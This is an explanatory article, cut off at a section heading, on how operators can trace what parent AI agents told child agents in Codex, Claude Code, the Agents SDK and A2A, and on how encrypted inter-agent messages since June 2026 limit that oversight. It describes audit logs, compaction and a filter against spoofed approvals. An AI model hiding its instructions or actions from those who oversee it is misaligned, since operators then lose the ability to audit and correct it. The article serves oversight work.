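# Tracing delegated tasks in multi-agent AI systems when the operator cannot read the messages between agents

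## What has to be known about a delegated task after an error

A multi-agent system is a program in which one AI agent splits a job into parts and starts other agents to do them. Software developers use such systems to search large codebases, run tests or edit many files at the same time. The agent that splits the job is the parent, and the agents it starts are its children, though product documents mostly call them subagents. Children can start their own children, so the agents form a tree, and the topmost one is the root.

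Tracing a delegated task means finding out afterwards what a parent agent asked a particular child agent to do. Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, used to be able to do this by opening a log file. Since June 2026, the log on the user's machine has in many cases held the instruction only in encrypted form, which OpenAI's servers can decrypt but the user cannot (The Decoder, *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents*).

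OpenAI's *Subagents*, an introduction to the feature in Codex, gives two main reasons for delegating. Independent parts of a task finish sooner when they run in parallel, and the main conversation stays free of test logs and search output that would otherwise bury the requirements. Keeping that output out of the main conversation also makes later investigation harder, because the parent agent's own record holds only the subagents' summaries of what they did.

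### The agent loop and who runs it

A language model by itself only produces text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how a program turns one into an agent. The program combines the user's request with other instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer for the user or a tool call, which is a request that the program do something, such as list the files in a folder. The program carries out the call, adds the result to the prompt and sends everything to the model again. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model returns a final answer.

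The prompt grows with every round, but a model can process only a limited number of tokens, which are small units of text, at once. This limit is called the context window, and it covers both input and output. When a conversation gets too long, compaction replaces older parts of it with a shorter substitute.

The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agents and is responsible for what they do. The provider is the company that serves the model. The client is the program on the operator's side that calls the provider, runs the tools and stores the session files. One example is Codex's command-line program, whose source code OpenAI publishes. Even with a single agent, the operator's side doesn't control the whole prompt. According to Bolin, the client determines the tools and the main instructions, but the provider's server writes the system message, which has the highest priority.

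The provider can handle a much larger share of the work when there are several agents. In the multi-agent mode of OpenAI's Responses API, the interface through which other programs call its models, OpenAI's servers start the child agents and carry the messages between them. The client must not execute those steps itself, but it still runs any tools that the developer has defined.

### Forty missing images

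Suppose an operator looks after a website with a blog, a shop and some documentation, all in one repository (a folder stored with its full version history). The repository has accumulated images that no page shows any more, and the operator asks an agent to remove them. This parent agent starts three child agents, one each for the blog, the shop and the documentation. The shop child deletes 40 images that the product database still uses, and 40 product pages lose their photographs.

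The mistake is easy to make. The shop's templates, the files that lay out its pages, contain a placeholder where the name of a product photograph would go. The site fills it with a file name from the database whenever a customer opens the page. Searching the templates for any of the 40 photographs by name would therefore find nothing.

Restoring the files from version control takes a minute or two. Preventing a repeat is harder, because at least three explanations fit:

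- **A.** The parent assigned the wrong test. It told the child to delete every image "not referenced in the templates", and the child did exactly that.
- **B.** The parent assigned the right test, "not referenced anywhere", and the child carried it out badly: it searched the templates and never looked in the database.
- **C.** The parent assigned the right test and compaction lost it. Partway through the job a shorter text replaced the child's conversation, and in that text "unused" no longer came with its definition. The child then fell back on the templates.

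All three end in the same 40 deletions, and they may well leave the same commands in the log, a search through the template folder followed by the removals. *Codex Is Still Open Source*, an essay on the June change, describes A and B in general terms, as a parent assigning the wrong task or a child misinterpreting a correct one. As the essay points out, the operator can still see when the child started and what it ran afterwards. The operator can no longer read the sentence that would distinguish A from B.

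Each explanation calls for a different repair. Under A, the fault lies in the parent's message, and perhaps also in the operator's request, which never defined "unused". The operator should define the term in the request or add a standing rule that the parent must pass on such criteria word for word. Giving the child a more capable model would not help, because it would delete the same 40 images.

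Under B, the operator can leave the message as it is and change the child instead. The child may need access to the database, a stronger model, or an extra step in which it lists the places it has searched for each image before it deletes anything.

Under C, the message was correct, and the child would have handled a short job correctly. The operator should keep the test where compaction can't affect it, such as in a file that the child must reread just before deleting, or split the job into pieces too small to fill the context window. C is the explanation an operator is most likely to miss. Rerunning the task on a small test folder will probably succeed, because a short run never triggers compaction, and the operator may then dismiss the incident as a fluke.

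An operator who can't tell the three apart could make all the repairs at once, which is probably sensible for an image clean-up. But the operator still wouldn't know how much of the other work to distrust. If A is true, the blog and documentation children may have received the same bad test, and someone should check their deletions too. If B is true, the work to distrust is mainly the shop child's. If C is true, it is the work of any child that ran long enough to compact.

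### The five parts of an assignment

A child agent works from its standing instructions, inherited context, the task message, any later follow-ups, and its tools and permissions. A mistake can enter through any of these. Anthropic describes in unusual detail what a child has available when it starts in Claude Code, a coding agent of the same general kind as Codex.

Standing instructions apply to a child whatever its task. In Claude Code, each ordinary child has its own system prompt and usually also loads the project's CLAUDE.md files, in which operators write house rules. A line there saying that product photographs are stored in the database might have saved the 40 images. But Explore, the built-in child type for searching code, doesn't load those files, and operators can turn them off for other types too. In Codex, every custom agent file must include a field of developer instructions,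 according to the configuration page of OpenAI's *Subagents*. Some standing instructions come from the provider. In its multi-agent mode, OpenAI adds a message that explains to the root and the children how to start and contact other agents. Developers can add to this message but can't edit or remove it. OpenAI prints the text in its guide, so operators can read at least this part of the instructions.

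Inherited context is the part of the parent's conversation that is copied to the child. An ordinary child in Claude Code gets none of it, neither the earlier messages nor the files the parent has read, while a "fork" gets the entire conversation. In OpenAI's multi-agent mode, the parent decides how much to pass on through a setting called `fork_turns`. The same task message can mean different things depending on what the child inherits. Suppose the operator had mentioned before the clean-up that the shop now keeps its list of photographs in the database. A child with the whole conversation would have that remark in its context when it read "delete the unused images", but a child with only the task message would have to guess which images were unused.

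The parent, not the operator, writes the task message that states the child's job. Anthropic explains that even when the operator picks a particular child by name in Claude Code, the operator's message still goes to the parent, which writes the child's prompt. The operator's own request is nearly always still available, but it is therefore weak evidence of what the shop child read.

An investigator also needs the follow-up messages, because they can change the task. OpenAI gives agents one action that queues a message for another agent and a second that assigns more work and starts the recipient. A child agent in Claude Code treats messages from the agent that launched it as ordinary direction, including corrections halfway through a task. If the parent first sent the right test and then, twenty minutes later, added that checking the templates would be enough, the child would have obeyed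 and the parent would be at fault. An investigator with only the first message would settle on B and blame the wrong agent.

Tools and permissions limit what a child can do and affect how fair it is to blame the child. If the shop child had no tool for querying the database, it couldn't have applied "not referenced anywhere", however well it understood the phrase. It should have reported the problem instead of deleting, so B remains true in a sense, but whoever left the tool out shares the fault. OpenAI's multi-agent mode gives every agent in the tree the same tools. Claude Code lets the operator choose tools for each type of child, and by default it gives fewer built-in tools to children that run in the background.

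A child's configuration file is also an unreliable guide to its permissions. Claude Code ignores the permission mode in that file when the main conversation runs in certain modes, including the one that accepts file edits automatically. In Codex, the prompt describes the sandbox, which limits the files and networks a command can reach. Bolin notes that this sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool, and that tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. An investigator who reads in the prompt that the child could write to only one folder therefore knows only what limit applied to the shell tool.

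### Three kinds of hiding

Any of these parts may be missing from what the operator can read afterwards, and the chance of recovering it depends on how it was lost.

Sometimes the text was never recorded or has since been deleted. Claude Code lets an operator define a child in the command that starts a session, and Anthropic says this definition lasts for that session and is never saved to disk. If the operator didn't keep the command, the child's standing instructions may be gone. By default, Claude Code also deletes children's transcripts, the stored sequences of their messages and tool calls, after 30 days. An operator who first notices the missing photographs in week six may therefore have no transcript to open and have to rely on inference from other evidence.

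In other cases the operator has the file containing the text but can't read it, as with encrypted task messages and follow-ups in Codex. In the sample record that OpenAI publishes, the task field holds a string beginning with "enc_", while the child's name and the `fork_turns` setting are in plain text. The operator can see that a parent gave a child a task and how much of the conversation went with it, but can't read the wording needed to decide between A and B.

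The third possibility is that a summary has replaced the text. This compaction can itself cause an error, because the agent doing the work no longer has the original wording, so it is listed as explanation C. Encryption that works properly can hide the cause of an error but can't be the cause, because the child agent still receives the task as plain text.

The second and third kinds can also coincide. According to Bolin's history of Codex, an early form of compaction produced an ordinary written summary, but a later one returns an encrypted item instead. An operator may then have a summary of the task but be unable to read it. Claude Code makes it somewhat easier to check whether C is possible, because it logs each compaction in the child's transcript, with the number of tokens in use just before. If the shop child's transcript is complete and contains no such entry, compaction of the child's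 conversation can't have lost the test. The parent's conversation might still have been compacted before the parent wrote the message, and the test lost then. That would look like A in the child's transcript but need the repair for C.

### What the operator sees and what the provider sees

The provider may be able to read text that is hidden from the operator. *Codex Is Still Open Source* describes how the client receives an encrypted task, stores it and sends it back unchanged to OpenAI's servers, which decrypt it for the child agent. At that point the provider's systems have plain text that the operator doesn't have.

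The provider may not be able to produce it months later. Some customers have an arrangement under which OpenAI retains none of their data, and Bolin writes that for them the company keeps the decryption key but not the data. He was writing in January 2026, before the change to task messages, about encrypted reasoning, the model's intermediate working. If the same arrangement covers task messages, the operator has only the ciphertext and the provider has only the key, so both would have to cooperate to read the shop child's task again.

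The provider's record is also incomplete. The child agent in the shop example ran its commands on the operator's machine, and the provider received only the output that the client sent back. If the child never queried the product database, the provider's copy may not show that the 40 images were in use, and the provider would need the operator's knowledge of the site to recognise the deletions as a mistake. In its account of how it runs Codex internally, OpenAI says that security teams need to know "what telemetry exists to explain" agents' behaviour. Those teams work for the operator, who has to explain the missing photographs whether or not the provider can read the task.

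## How a parent agent passes a task to a child agent

A parent agent delegates by making a tool call with the task message as one of the arguments. Systems differ in which program carries out the call, what context is sent with it, and who keeps a copy.

### One delegation in OpenAI's hosted mode

Suppose the website clean-up runs in OpenAI's multi-agent mode, which is still in beta. OpenAI adds standing instructions telling the root agent that it is `/root`, the primary agent in a team, and that it can choose how much context to pass on. Each child gets a different version, telling it that its final response goes directly to its parent. Neither version includes an instruction for parents to repeat the operator's criteria in task messages or for children to ask about tasks they find unclear, so an operator who wants either behavior has to add the instruction.

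The parent then calls `spawn_agent` with a name for the child (say, `shop`), a `fork_turns` setting and the task message. OpenAI's servers start the child and send the client two records linked by a shared `call_id`. The record of the call contains the arguments and the calling agent's name, and the record of the result contains the child's full path, `/root/shop`. The client can read all of this except the message, which arrives as ciphertext.

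The path also shows who wrote the task. If `/root/reviewer` starts a child called `tester`, that child becomes `/root/reviewer/tester`, so an operator who traces damage to the tester knows that the reviewer, not the root, gave it its first task. OpenAI limits how many children can be active at once (three by default), but not how deep the tree can grow. In a deep tree, several agents may have reworded the operator's request before it reaches the agent that acts on it.

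On the server, the child receives the task in readable form, below a short header that gives the message type (`NEW_TASK`), the recipient and the sender.

Once the child starts working, the operator can see more. When the child needs one of the developer's own tools, such as a program that runs shell commands, the server sends the client a function call labelled with the child's path. The client runs the call and returns the output, so a log of these calls would show the 40 deletions in plain text under `/root/shop`. The child's ordinary text also streams to the client as readable text, and OpenAI's longer sample programs print it with the path in front. The mode doesn't support reasoning summaries, so the operator can't get a summary of why the child chose to search the templates.

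When the child finishes, the server delivers its last response to the parent as a message of type `FINAL_ANSWER`. The client receives this as an `agent_message` item with the author and recipient in plain text and the content encrypted. The same answer has usually already been streamed as ordinary text, so an operator who kept the stream can read what the shop child reported, but not what the parent asked for.

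How much of this is saved depends on the client. OpenAI's shortest example keeps only the root's final answer. According to a comment in a longer example, the completed response includes items that may never appear as separate events in the stream, so a client that logs only those events can miss part of the exchange. When the `store` setting is off, the sample client keeps every item, including ciphertext, and sends them all back with the next request. If `store` is on, the client can send just the previous response's ID and OpenAI's servers supply the rest, so it could run the whole clean-up without saving any items itself.

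Two of the mode's five other actions can send new text to a child that is already running. A turn here is the work an agent does between receiving a new input and responding.

- `send_message` queues a message for another agent without starting a new turn.
- `followup_task` gives an existing child more work and starts or resumes its turn.
- `wait_agent` makes the calling agent wait for an update in its mailbox.
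- `interrupt_agent` stops another agent's current turn but leaves its context in place.
- `list_agents` returns the tree, with each agent's status and its `last_task_message`.

OpenAI also offers a managed service with its own record format. According to the service's reference, *Agents*, the item that records the start of a child agent has a task field that can hold either plain text or ciphertext, so the format allows the task to be readable.

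### Fresh start or inherited history

Codex also has the `fork_turns` setting. Shi's *Codex Source Dive (III)*, based on Codex's published source code, describes three values: none of the parent's turns, all of them, or a chosen number of the most recent ones.

A child agent that receives none of the parent's context starts with only its standing instructions and the task message. It takes little compute to run and has little to distract it, but the message has to contain everything specific to the job. An investigator who can read that message therefore knows most of what the child was assigned. If the message doesn't include the operator's definition of "unused", the child probably never saw it.

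A child agent that inherits the whole conversation can work from a much vaguer message. "Do the shop" might be enough, because the child's context already contains the request and everything the parent has found out. The task message is then a smaller part of the assignment, so encrypting it hides less from the operator, as long as the operator can still read the parent's side of the conversation.

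The intermediate setting is easier to get wrong. Suppose the operator mentioned the product database in the first turn, talked about the blog for three turns, and then asked for the clean-up. A parent that passes on only the last two turns omits the remark about the database. Someone who later reads the parent's transcript will find the remark and may assume that the shop child received it too. The record shows `fork_turns` in plain text, so the operator can count back to check whether the child received the remark, unless compaction had already replaced those turns.

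Inheriting more can also cause errors. A child with the entire conversation reads the request for the whole site, including the parts that the parent gave to other children, and could start on their work. It may also pick up instructions meant only for the parent. In *Add MultiAgentV2 root and subagent context hints*, the Codex developer jif-oai gives this problem as the reason for a code change. A child with copied history could see its parent's startup guidance, which might be out of date or conflict with its own, before it reached the guidance written for it. The change gives root agents and children separate guidance texts.

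### Later messages can change the task

If a parent uses `followup_task` to give the shop child a second job, the new message can override the first, but both stay in the child's context. A parent can also interrupt a child halfway through a task and redirect it. If the new instruction doesn't clearly cancel the old one, the child has to work out how they fit together, and the operator would need to read both to judge whether it did so sensibly.

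The new instruction needn't come from the parent either. Vaughan's *Multi-Agent v2 in Codex CLI*, an article on a blog about Codex, gives an example in which one agent writes directly to the agent whose code it is reviewing and gets a fault corrected. In the clean-up, the blog child could tell the shop child that searching the templates had worked well. If the shop child then dropped a correct test that the parent had given it, explanation A would be wrong, and B would leave out the blog child's part in the mistake.

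Even without reading the messages, the operator can look for signs that the child's task changed. Each `agent_message` item names its author and recipient, so a message to `/root/shop` just before the first deletion is a reason to doubt that the original task still applied. OpenAI's sample items have no timestamps, so a client that needs exact times has to add them as the items arrive.

`list_agents` is less useful than it seems, because after a follow-up its task field, `last_task_message`, would presumably hold the second task and not the first. Shi lists this field among the details that Codex's registry keeps for each agent.

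### Codex starts its children on the operator's machine

In Codex, the client creates the children itself and asks the provider only for the model's output. Shi calls each child a thread, meaning a conversation that the client saves and can continue later. When a parent calls `spawn_agent`, the client goes through roughly these steps:

1. It reads the arguments, including the child's name, the message and `fork_turns`.
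2. It builds the child's configuration from the parent's current turn, with the same working folder, sandbox and approval policy.
3. It applies any special role, with its own instructions, and any different model.
4. It registers the child under its path and saves the link between parent and child.
5. It sends the message to the child as its first input.

Codex can use the saved links to rebuild the tree after a restart, and an investigator can use them to trace any child back to the root. That trace helps when someone asks why a child was able to delete files. OpenAI notes that a child gets the sandbox and approval choices the operator made during the session, even if the child's configuration file sets different defaults.

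The operator may be unable to read a task even when the client starts the child agents locally. Tasks changed to ciphertext in version 0.138.0, according to Vaughan (2026), but later versions of the client still start the child agents locally.

Older logs, from the first version of the feature (V1), also identify children differently, using opaque thread IDs instead of paths. Vaughan's articles differ on whether a V1 parent could correct a child that was already running. *Multi-Agent v2 in Codex CLI* states that it could not, but *Codex CLI Multi-Agent v2* (Vaughan, 2026) lists a V1 tool, `send_input`, for this purpose. The named tool is the more specific evidence, so anyone with a V1 log should check it for follow-ups too.

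Early releases of V2 had `assign_task` instead of the current `followup_task`, and a yes-or-no setting called `fork_context` instead of `fork_turns`. Vaughan gives "no" as the default for `fork_context`, so a child in those releases normally started without the parent's context. In the newer tool description, a parent that leaves out `fork_turns` passes on all of its context. A child that received a short task message in an old log may therefore have known much less than one that received the same message in a recent log.

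Codex has one feature that lets an operator reconstruct tasks without reading each message. `spawn_agents_on_csv`, which OpenAI labels experimental, starts one child for each row of a spreadsheet. The parent supplies a template such as "Review {path} owned by {owner}", and Codex fills in the values from each row. The exported results include the original rows, so anyone who has the template can reconstruct the text of each child's task. In OpenAI's example, the operator writes the template in the request, but the parent still has to copy it into the call correctly.

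### Claude Code keeps the task in readable files

A parent agent in Claude Code starts a child by calling the Agent tool. According to Anthropic, the prompt string in that call is the only content the parent passes to the child, unless the child is a fork. The child also starts with some material the parent didn't write, such as a snapshot of the repository's version-control status and a list of other named agents it can contact.

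The client saves each child's transcript in a separate file on the operator's machine, named after the child's ID. Pearce, in *Inside the subagent trace file*, describes a small companion file next to each transcript that records the type of child, the parent's short description of the job and the ID of the tool call that started the child. If a parent starts three children within seconds of each other, the tool call ID connects the shop child to the right prompt. Within the default 30 days, the operator could decide between A and B by opening a couple of files.

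A child agent can receive follow-up messages from its parent, from another agent that has the messaging tool, or from the operator. According to Anthropic, anything the operator types in a child's open transcript goes to that child, so an operator tracing an instruction may find that they sent it themselves. A finished child can also resume with its full history, so an earlier job may still affect what it does later.

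Recent versions let the parent start forks on its own by default, so it's worth checking early whether the child was a fork. A fork has the same system prompt, tools, model and conversation history as its parent, so a very short task message doesn't mean the parent explained the job badly.

Only the child's final message returns to the parent, and Claude Code may alter it slightly. It scans the message for text that imitates its control tags, and may insert a backslash or add a warning line at the top. It also marks the report as the child's words, so the parent doesn't mistake an approval claimed in it for the operator's. The parent may then summarise the report before the operator reads it. The shop child's transcript is better evidence of what it thought it had done than the parent's account is.

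### Shared task lists and shared state

Sometimes an agent takes a task from a shared list instead of receiving it from another agent. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes agent teams, in which several full sessions work from one task list. The feature is experimental and off by default. Teammates pick jobs from the list, and Anthropic says they can also message each other directly. The shop agent may have taken the entry "remove unused images" without anyone assigning it. The operator would then want to know who wrote the entry and whether anyone edited it before the agent claimed it.

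Teammates load the project's standing instructions but don't inherit the lead agent's conversation, according to a walkthrough on the developer blog alexop. They coordinate only through messages and task files on disk. The walkthrough also describes a clean-up step that deletes the task files after all the teammates have shut down, so an operator who hasn't copied the files by then loses the task list.

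In LangGraph, a framework for building agent programs, each step reads from a shared data structure and writes its results back to it. An agent's task is whatever the structure contained when the agent's step began, and later steps may overwrite it. To trace the task, an investigator would need a snapshot from that moment, because a log of messages might not include the value that defined the task.

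### Handoffs transfer the whole conversation

In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents into other software, one agent can delegate to another through a handoff. The first agent calls a tool such as `transfer_to_refund_agent`, and the second agent takes over the conversation. OpenAI's *Handoffs* says that the second agent sees the entire conversation history by default. There may be no task message, because the conversation and the second agent's instructions already define the job. Even without one, developers can require the first agent to give a reason for the handoff and can log that reason.

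They can also filter what the new agent sees. One ready-made filter removes all tool calls from the history. According to OpenAI, a filter can shorten the model's input without changing the items saved as session history, so even a complete log can be misleading. Suppose the first agent in the clean-up looked up the product photographs in the database and then handed the job over, and a filter removed the lookup. An investigator would still find the lookup in the saved history and reasonably conclude that the second agent had known about the 40 photographs, although that agent never saw the lookup. To avoid this mistake, the operator needs to know which filter ran as well as what the log contains.

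Another setting, `nest_handoff_history`, collapses the earlier conversation into a single message before the new agent reads it. Whether it is on by default depends on the library version.

The SDK also supports an arrangement closer to parent and child. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* recommends calling a specialist agent as a tool when the main agent should remain responsible for the final answer. The main agent calls the specialist and gets a result back, without handing over the conversation.

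### Tasks for another organisation's agent

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is a standard for agents that different companies may have built and run separately. An operator might use it to send the image clean-up to an agency that looks after the shop. The calling agent sends a message, and the agency's server can create a task with an ID, a status, a message history and a place for results. According to Google Cloud's reference, the history stores the task's turns.

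The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists "Opaque Execution" among its principles, meaning that agents can work together without sharing their plans, thoughts or tool implementations. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, the caller instead gets a card that describes the remote agent, a task ID and the states that the task passes through.

In OpenAI's hosted mode, the operator can read the child's commands but not its instruction. A2A is almost the reverse. The operator's own agent wrote the instruction, so the operator has the text if it saved it, but only the agency can see the commands that the remote agent runs. The operator can check whether the request contained the right test. If it did, the agency has to find out why 40 images disappeared.

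The remote agent may also have children, whose task messages the caller never sees. Pydantic's software for running A2A servers provides for two stores, one for tasks and their message history in the protocol's format and another for the conversation context in whatever form suits the agent. A copy of the task store could match the operator's records exactly and still leave out what the remote agent had in its context when it deleted the files.

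Version 1.0 of the protocol made the shared part easier to recover. A caller can request a task and choose how much of its history to include, and a new function lists all the tasks the caller is allowed to see. The Agentic AI Foundation points out that before this version, a client that lost its task IDs could not recover the work.

### The systems compared

| System | Who writes the task | What context travels with it | Where the readable text is kept by default |
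|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hosted multi-agent mode | The parent agent | None, some or all of the parent's turns, as `fork_turns` specifies | Nowhere on the operator's side; the client receives ciphertext |
| Codex before version 0.138.0 | The parent agent | Nothing, or a copy of the parent's history | The session log on the operator's machine |
| Codex V2 since version 0.138.0 | The parent agent | None, some or all of the parent's turns | Nowhere on the operator's side; the session log holds ciphertext |
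| Claude Code, ordinary child | The parent agent | None of the conversation; usually the project's standing instructions | Transcripts on the operator's machine; the child's is deleted after 30 days |
| Claude Code, fork | The parent agent, or the operator through a command | The whole conversation | Transcripts on the operator's machine, with the same 30-day limit |
| Claude Code, agent team | Whoever adds the entry to the shared list | The project's standing instructions, but not the lead's conversation | Task files on the operator's machine, until clean-up |
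| Handoff in the Agents SDK | Often no one; the conversation serves as the task | The whole history, unless the developer filters or collapses it | The session history, if the developer's program saves one |
| A2A | The calling agent | Whatever the caller puts in its message | The task history on the remote server, and the caller's own log if it keeps one |

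## How the task message is encrypted, and why

The Codex client passes on encrypted task messages without being able to read them.

The connection between the client and OpenAI's servers is encrypted, as on any secure website, so the programs at both ends can read the traffic but outsiders cannot. The task message has a second layer of encryption, and only OpenAI has the key. This second layer therefore keeps the message from the operator and anyone else who can open the session files.

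### From the parent's model to the child's

*Codex Is Still Open Source* traces the route through Codex. For the shop child in the image clean-up, it would run like this:

1. The client sends OpenAI the parent's conversation and the list of tools that the parent can call, including `spawn_agent`.
2. The parent's model writes a call to `spawn_agent`. At this point the task is plain text on OpenAI's servers.
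3. The Responses API encrypts the task and returns the call to the client.
4. The client saves the ciphertext in the session log. When it starts the child, it sends the same ciphertext back to the API.
5. The API decrypts the task and gives the plain text to the child's model.

The essay also shows what happened to the log entry for a task:

```
Before:  {"message":"Review the authentication changes and report regressions."}
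After:   {"message":"<ciphertext>"}
```

As Vaughan (2026) explains, the change encrypts the `message` argument of the call. The other arguments stay as they were.

A French trade-press article, *L'outil CLI de Codex d'OpenAI chiffre désormais les instructions*, reports that Codex's saved record of these messages still has a field for readable content, but Codex now fills only the field for encrypted content. OpenAI's developers also removed the short previews of encrypted tasks, in a code change titled "Clear encrypted agent task previews". *Codex Is Still Open Source* concludes that the developers removed the readable text by design and that its absence is not a display fault.

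The server usually has to decrypt a task message many times. Each of the shop child's requests, for example, includes its encrypted task along with the rest of the conversation. The parent's history also contains the ciphertext, in the call that started the child. The server presumably decrypts it there too, because otherwise the parent would have no readable record of the task it assigned. A saved session is therefore fully usable only while OpenAI can still decrypt its messages.

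According to The Decoder, several developers found that a task never reached the child because the server couldn't decrypt it. This sometimes happened even when parent and child used the same model, so a mismatch between models can't explain every failure. A shop child that never received its task is unlikely to delete anything, so this failure is less dangerous than a wrong test, but it can make the log confusing. The parent may start another child for the same job, and an investigator who can't read either message may mistake the retry for a separate assignment.

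In the hosted mode, OpenAI's servers start the child agent, so the task doesn't have to pass through the client first. The client still receives an encrypted copy. OpenAI tells developers to keep the records of these calls if they need them "for replay or tracing". Developers can replay the calls because the server can decrypt whatever the client sends back, but they can trace the calls only partly because they can't read the task's wording.

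### What stays readable

The encryption covers the messages between agents and leaves most of the child's work in plain text.

| Part of the record | Codex V2 | OpenAI's hosted mode |
|---|---|---|
| Child's name and place in the tree | Readable | Readable |
| Sender and recipient of a message | Readable | Readable |
| Time of a message | Readable | Absent from OpenAI's sample items; the client can add it |
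| Amount of inherited context (`fork_turns`) | Readable | Readable |
| First task message | Ciphertext | Ciphertext |
| Follow-ups and other messages between agents | Ciphertext | Ciphertext |
| Child's tool calls and commands, with their output | Readable | Readable for tools that the client runs |
| File changes | Readable | Readable if the child makes them through those tools |
| Child's final answer | Readable | Ciphertext in the message to the parent, but usually readable in the child's own output |
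| Reasoning | Ciphertext | Ciphertext |
| Reasoning summaries | Reportedly empty for GPT-5.6 in July 2026 | Unsupported |

In the hosted mode, an operator who saved the completed response but not the stream should still have the children's final answers. OpenAI's shortest example picks the root's answer out of that response by checking the agent's name, which would be unnecessary if the response contained only the root's messages.

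Messages that a child sends while it is still working are harder to recover. Suppose the shop child used `send_message` to ask the parent whether the database might list some of the photographs, and the parent replied that checking the templates was enough. Both messages would reach the client as ciphertext, and neither agent would have reason to repeat them in its ordinary output. The operator would see a message go from `/root/shop` to `/root`, another come back, and then 40 deletions. The operator could not read the exchange that showed the parent was at fault, and the child's final answer might not mention it.

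The readable `agent` attribute on each item in the hosted mode can mislead an investigator, because it names the agent that made a tool call but the recipient of an `agent_message`. A program that sorts the log by this attribute would list the shop child's question under the root, its recipient. The investigator can find who wrote a message in the separate `author` field.

A reasoning summary, a short readable account of a model's intermediate working, might have filled part of the gap. The parent may well have worked out what the shop child should check before calling `spawn_agent`, and a summary could have included that. However, the hosted mode does not allow these summaries, and the software vendor Hyrax (2026) reported that summaries for GPT-5.6 came back as empty placeholders in Codex. Hyrax quotes a contributor to a GitHub discussion who had relied on the model's visible thinking so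 that it, or another model, could review where a session had gone wrong, and these reviews no longer worked without that text.

The operator also loses a chance to prevent damage. When the task was readable, a person or program on the operator's machine could have checked it before the child ran its first command. The operator can still control the commands themselves. OpenAI describes doing this for its own staff with rules that match the opening words of a command, such as one that lets Codex view pull requests on GitHub. A rule like this could make Codex ask before it deletes any file, but it can't distinguish a harmless deletion from a damaging one. In the shop, the command to remove an unused banner would differ from the command to remove a product photograph only in the file name.

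### The change in Codex, June to November 2026

OpenAI introduced the encryption in pull request 26210, "Encrypt multi-agent v2 message payloads", a proposed change to Codex's source code that it merged on 5 June 2026. In *The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap*, Vaughan (2026) dates version 0.138.0, the first release with encrypted tasks, to 8 June and reports that earlier versions stored the messages in plain text. Logs from before the upgrade should still be readable, since the change concerns how Codex transmits new messages.

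The pull request covered `spawn_agent`, `send_message` and `followup_task`, but did not change V1, the older version of the feature. From then on, operators could read tasks in V1 sessions but not in V2 sessions.

The main complaint followed on 13 June as issue 28058, a public bug report on GitHub. *Regression*, posted by the user ignatremizov, takes its title from the programmers' word for an update that breaks something that used to work. Vaughan identifies ignatremizov as Ignat Remizov, chief technology officer of the payment service Zolvat. Remizov asked OpenAI to keep the encrypted delivery and save a readable copy of the task alongside it. In the same discussion, Remizov compared the situation to building Skynet, the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films, and then being unable to audit it.

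At first, operators could avoid the encryption by leaving V2 off, but that stopped working for some models. Issue 31097, which Vaughan dates to 4 July, reported that GPT-5.5 used V2 even when the user had disabled it. According to Hyrax, the metadata that describes GPT-5.6 Sol to Codex also turns V2 on automatically. An operator could therefore lose the readable tasks by switching models, without changing any multi-agent setting.

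Reports from July disagree about whether task messages are encrypted for GPT-5.5. The Decoder wrote that OpenAI had apparently moved the model back to the readable path, and that forced encryption now applied to Sol and Terra, the larger variants of GPT-5.6. Luna, the smallest variant, still used the readable path. But *Encrypted Subagent Delegation* (Vaughan, 2026) still listed GPT-5.5 as encrypted on 17 July, three days after the release of version 0.144.4. The two reports may describe different versions, and The Decoder's "apparently" is a reason for caution. An operator can check a particular installation by giving one child agent a trivial task and seeing whether the message is readable in the log. The test is worth repeating after each update or change of model.

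OpenAI said little publicly. Vaughan reports that an OpenAI contributor declined the requested change and said that "the protocol remains under development", and elsewhere cites the trade publication InfoWorld as the source of the remark. On 27 July the issue was still open, and Vaughan wrote that OpenAI had given no official response. Both accounts can be true if the contributor was not speaking for the company. The remark leaves open whether OpenAI will add a readable copy later.

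The French article describes developers who stopped using child agents or moved to open-source tools from other suppliers. Vaughan also relays an analyst's complaint that developers could no longer tell whether a failure came from bad delegation, bad orchestration or bad reasoning. The complaint slightly overstates the change. Developers lost the wording of the tasks in June, but Codex's logs already held reasoning only as ciphertext, a practice OpenAI had documented in May 2025.

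In November 2026, OpenAI's guide to the hosted mode still described messages between agents as encrypted. The mode was still in beta, and OpenAI warned that the record formats might change. By then it worked with GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol and every GPT-5.6 model, including Luna, for which the guide makes no exception. Luna's tasks were therefore probably readable in Codex because of the path Codex used for that model, and an operator who moved the same work to the hosted mode would get ciphertext. The guide covers the API and not the Codex client, so it can't establish what a current version of Codex writes to its log, but it makes it unlikely that OpenAI had stopped encrypting these messages.

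### Is it a way to carry state?

OpenAI has confirmed the change but not the reason for it, according to The Decoder, and the pull request gave no reason either. Everything said about motives is conjecture, even from people who know the code well, though some conjectures fit the known facts better than others. If a readable copy on the operator's machine wouldn't defeat the supposed purpose, OpenAI could give Remizov what he asked for without giving up much.

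The most innocent explanation for the encryption is privacy. *OpenAI ujawnia architekturę agenta Codex CLI*, an article on the Polish technology site PurePC, says that Codex resends the whole conversation with each request because storing earlier session data, though technically simpler, would have conflicted with OpenAI's privacy promises to business customers, who don't want their code saved on its servers.

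This design makes reasoning difficult to handle. OpenAI wants the model to have its earlier reasoning in the next request, but it doesn't want the customer to read that reasoning and has promised some customers not to keep it. OpenAI solves this by sending the reasoning to the client as ciphertext. It may encrypt task messages for the same reason or to keep them from competitors, and The Decoder considers the two explanations equally plausible.

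The explanation works for reasoning because OpenAI had already decided to hide it, but a task message can travel through the client unencrypted. Until June, Codex carried tasks in plain text without OpenAI having to store them, and it still carries the operator's own requests in plain text. Encryption also adds little privacy on the operator's disk, because the same log contains the child's commands and their output in plain text.

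OpenAI's guide includes examples with the hosted mode's `store` setting turned on, yet it describes messages between agents as encrypted and mentions no exception. This also suggests that encryption does more than keep plain text off the server, since one might otherwise expect readable messages when a developer turns storage on. The evidence isn't conclusive, because OpenAI may simply prefer to use one format for both settings. But carrying state explains at most why the hidden text travels as ciphertext, not why OpenAI hides the task in the first place.

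A readable local copy wouldn't interfere with this purpose, because it would stay on the operator's machine and OpenAI's servers would store nothing extra.

### Is it protection against tampering?

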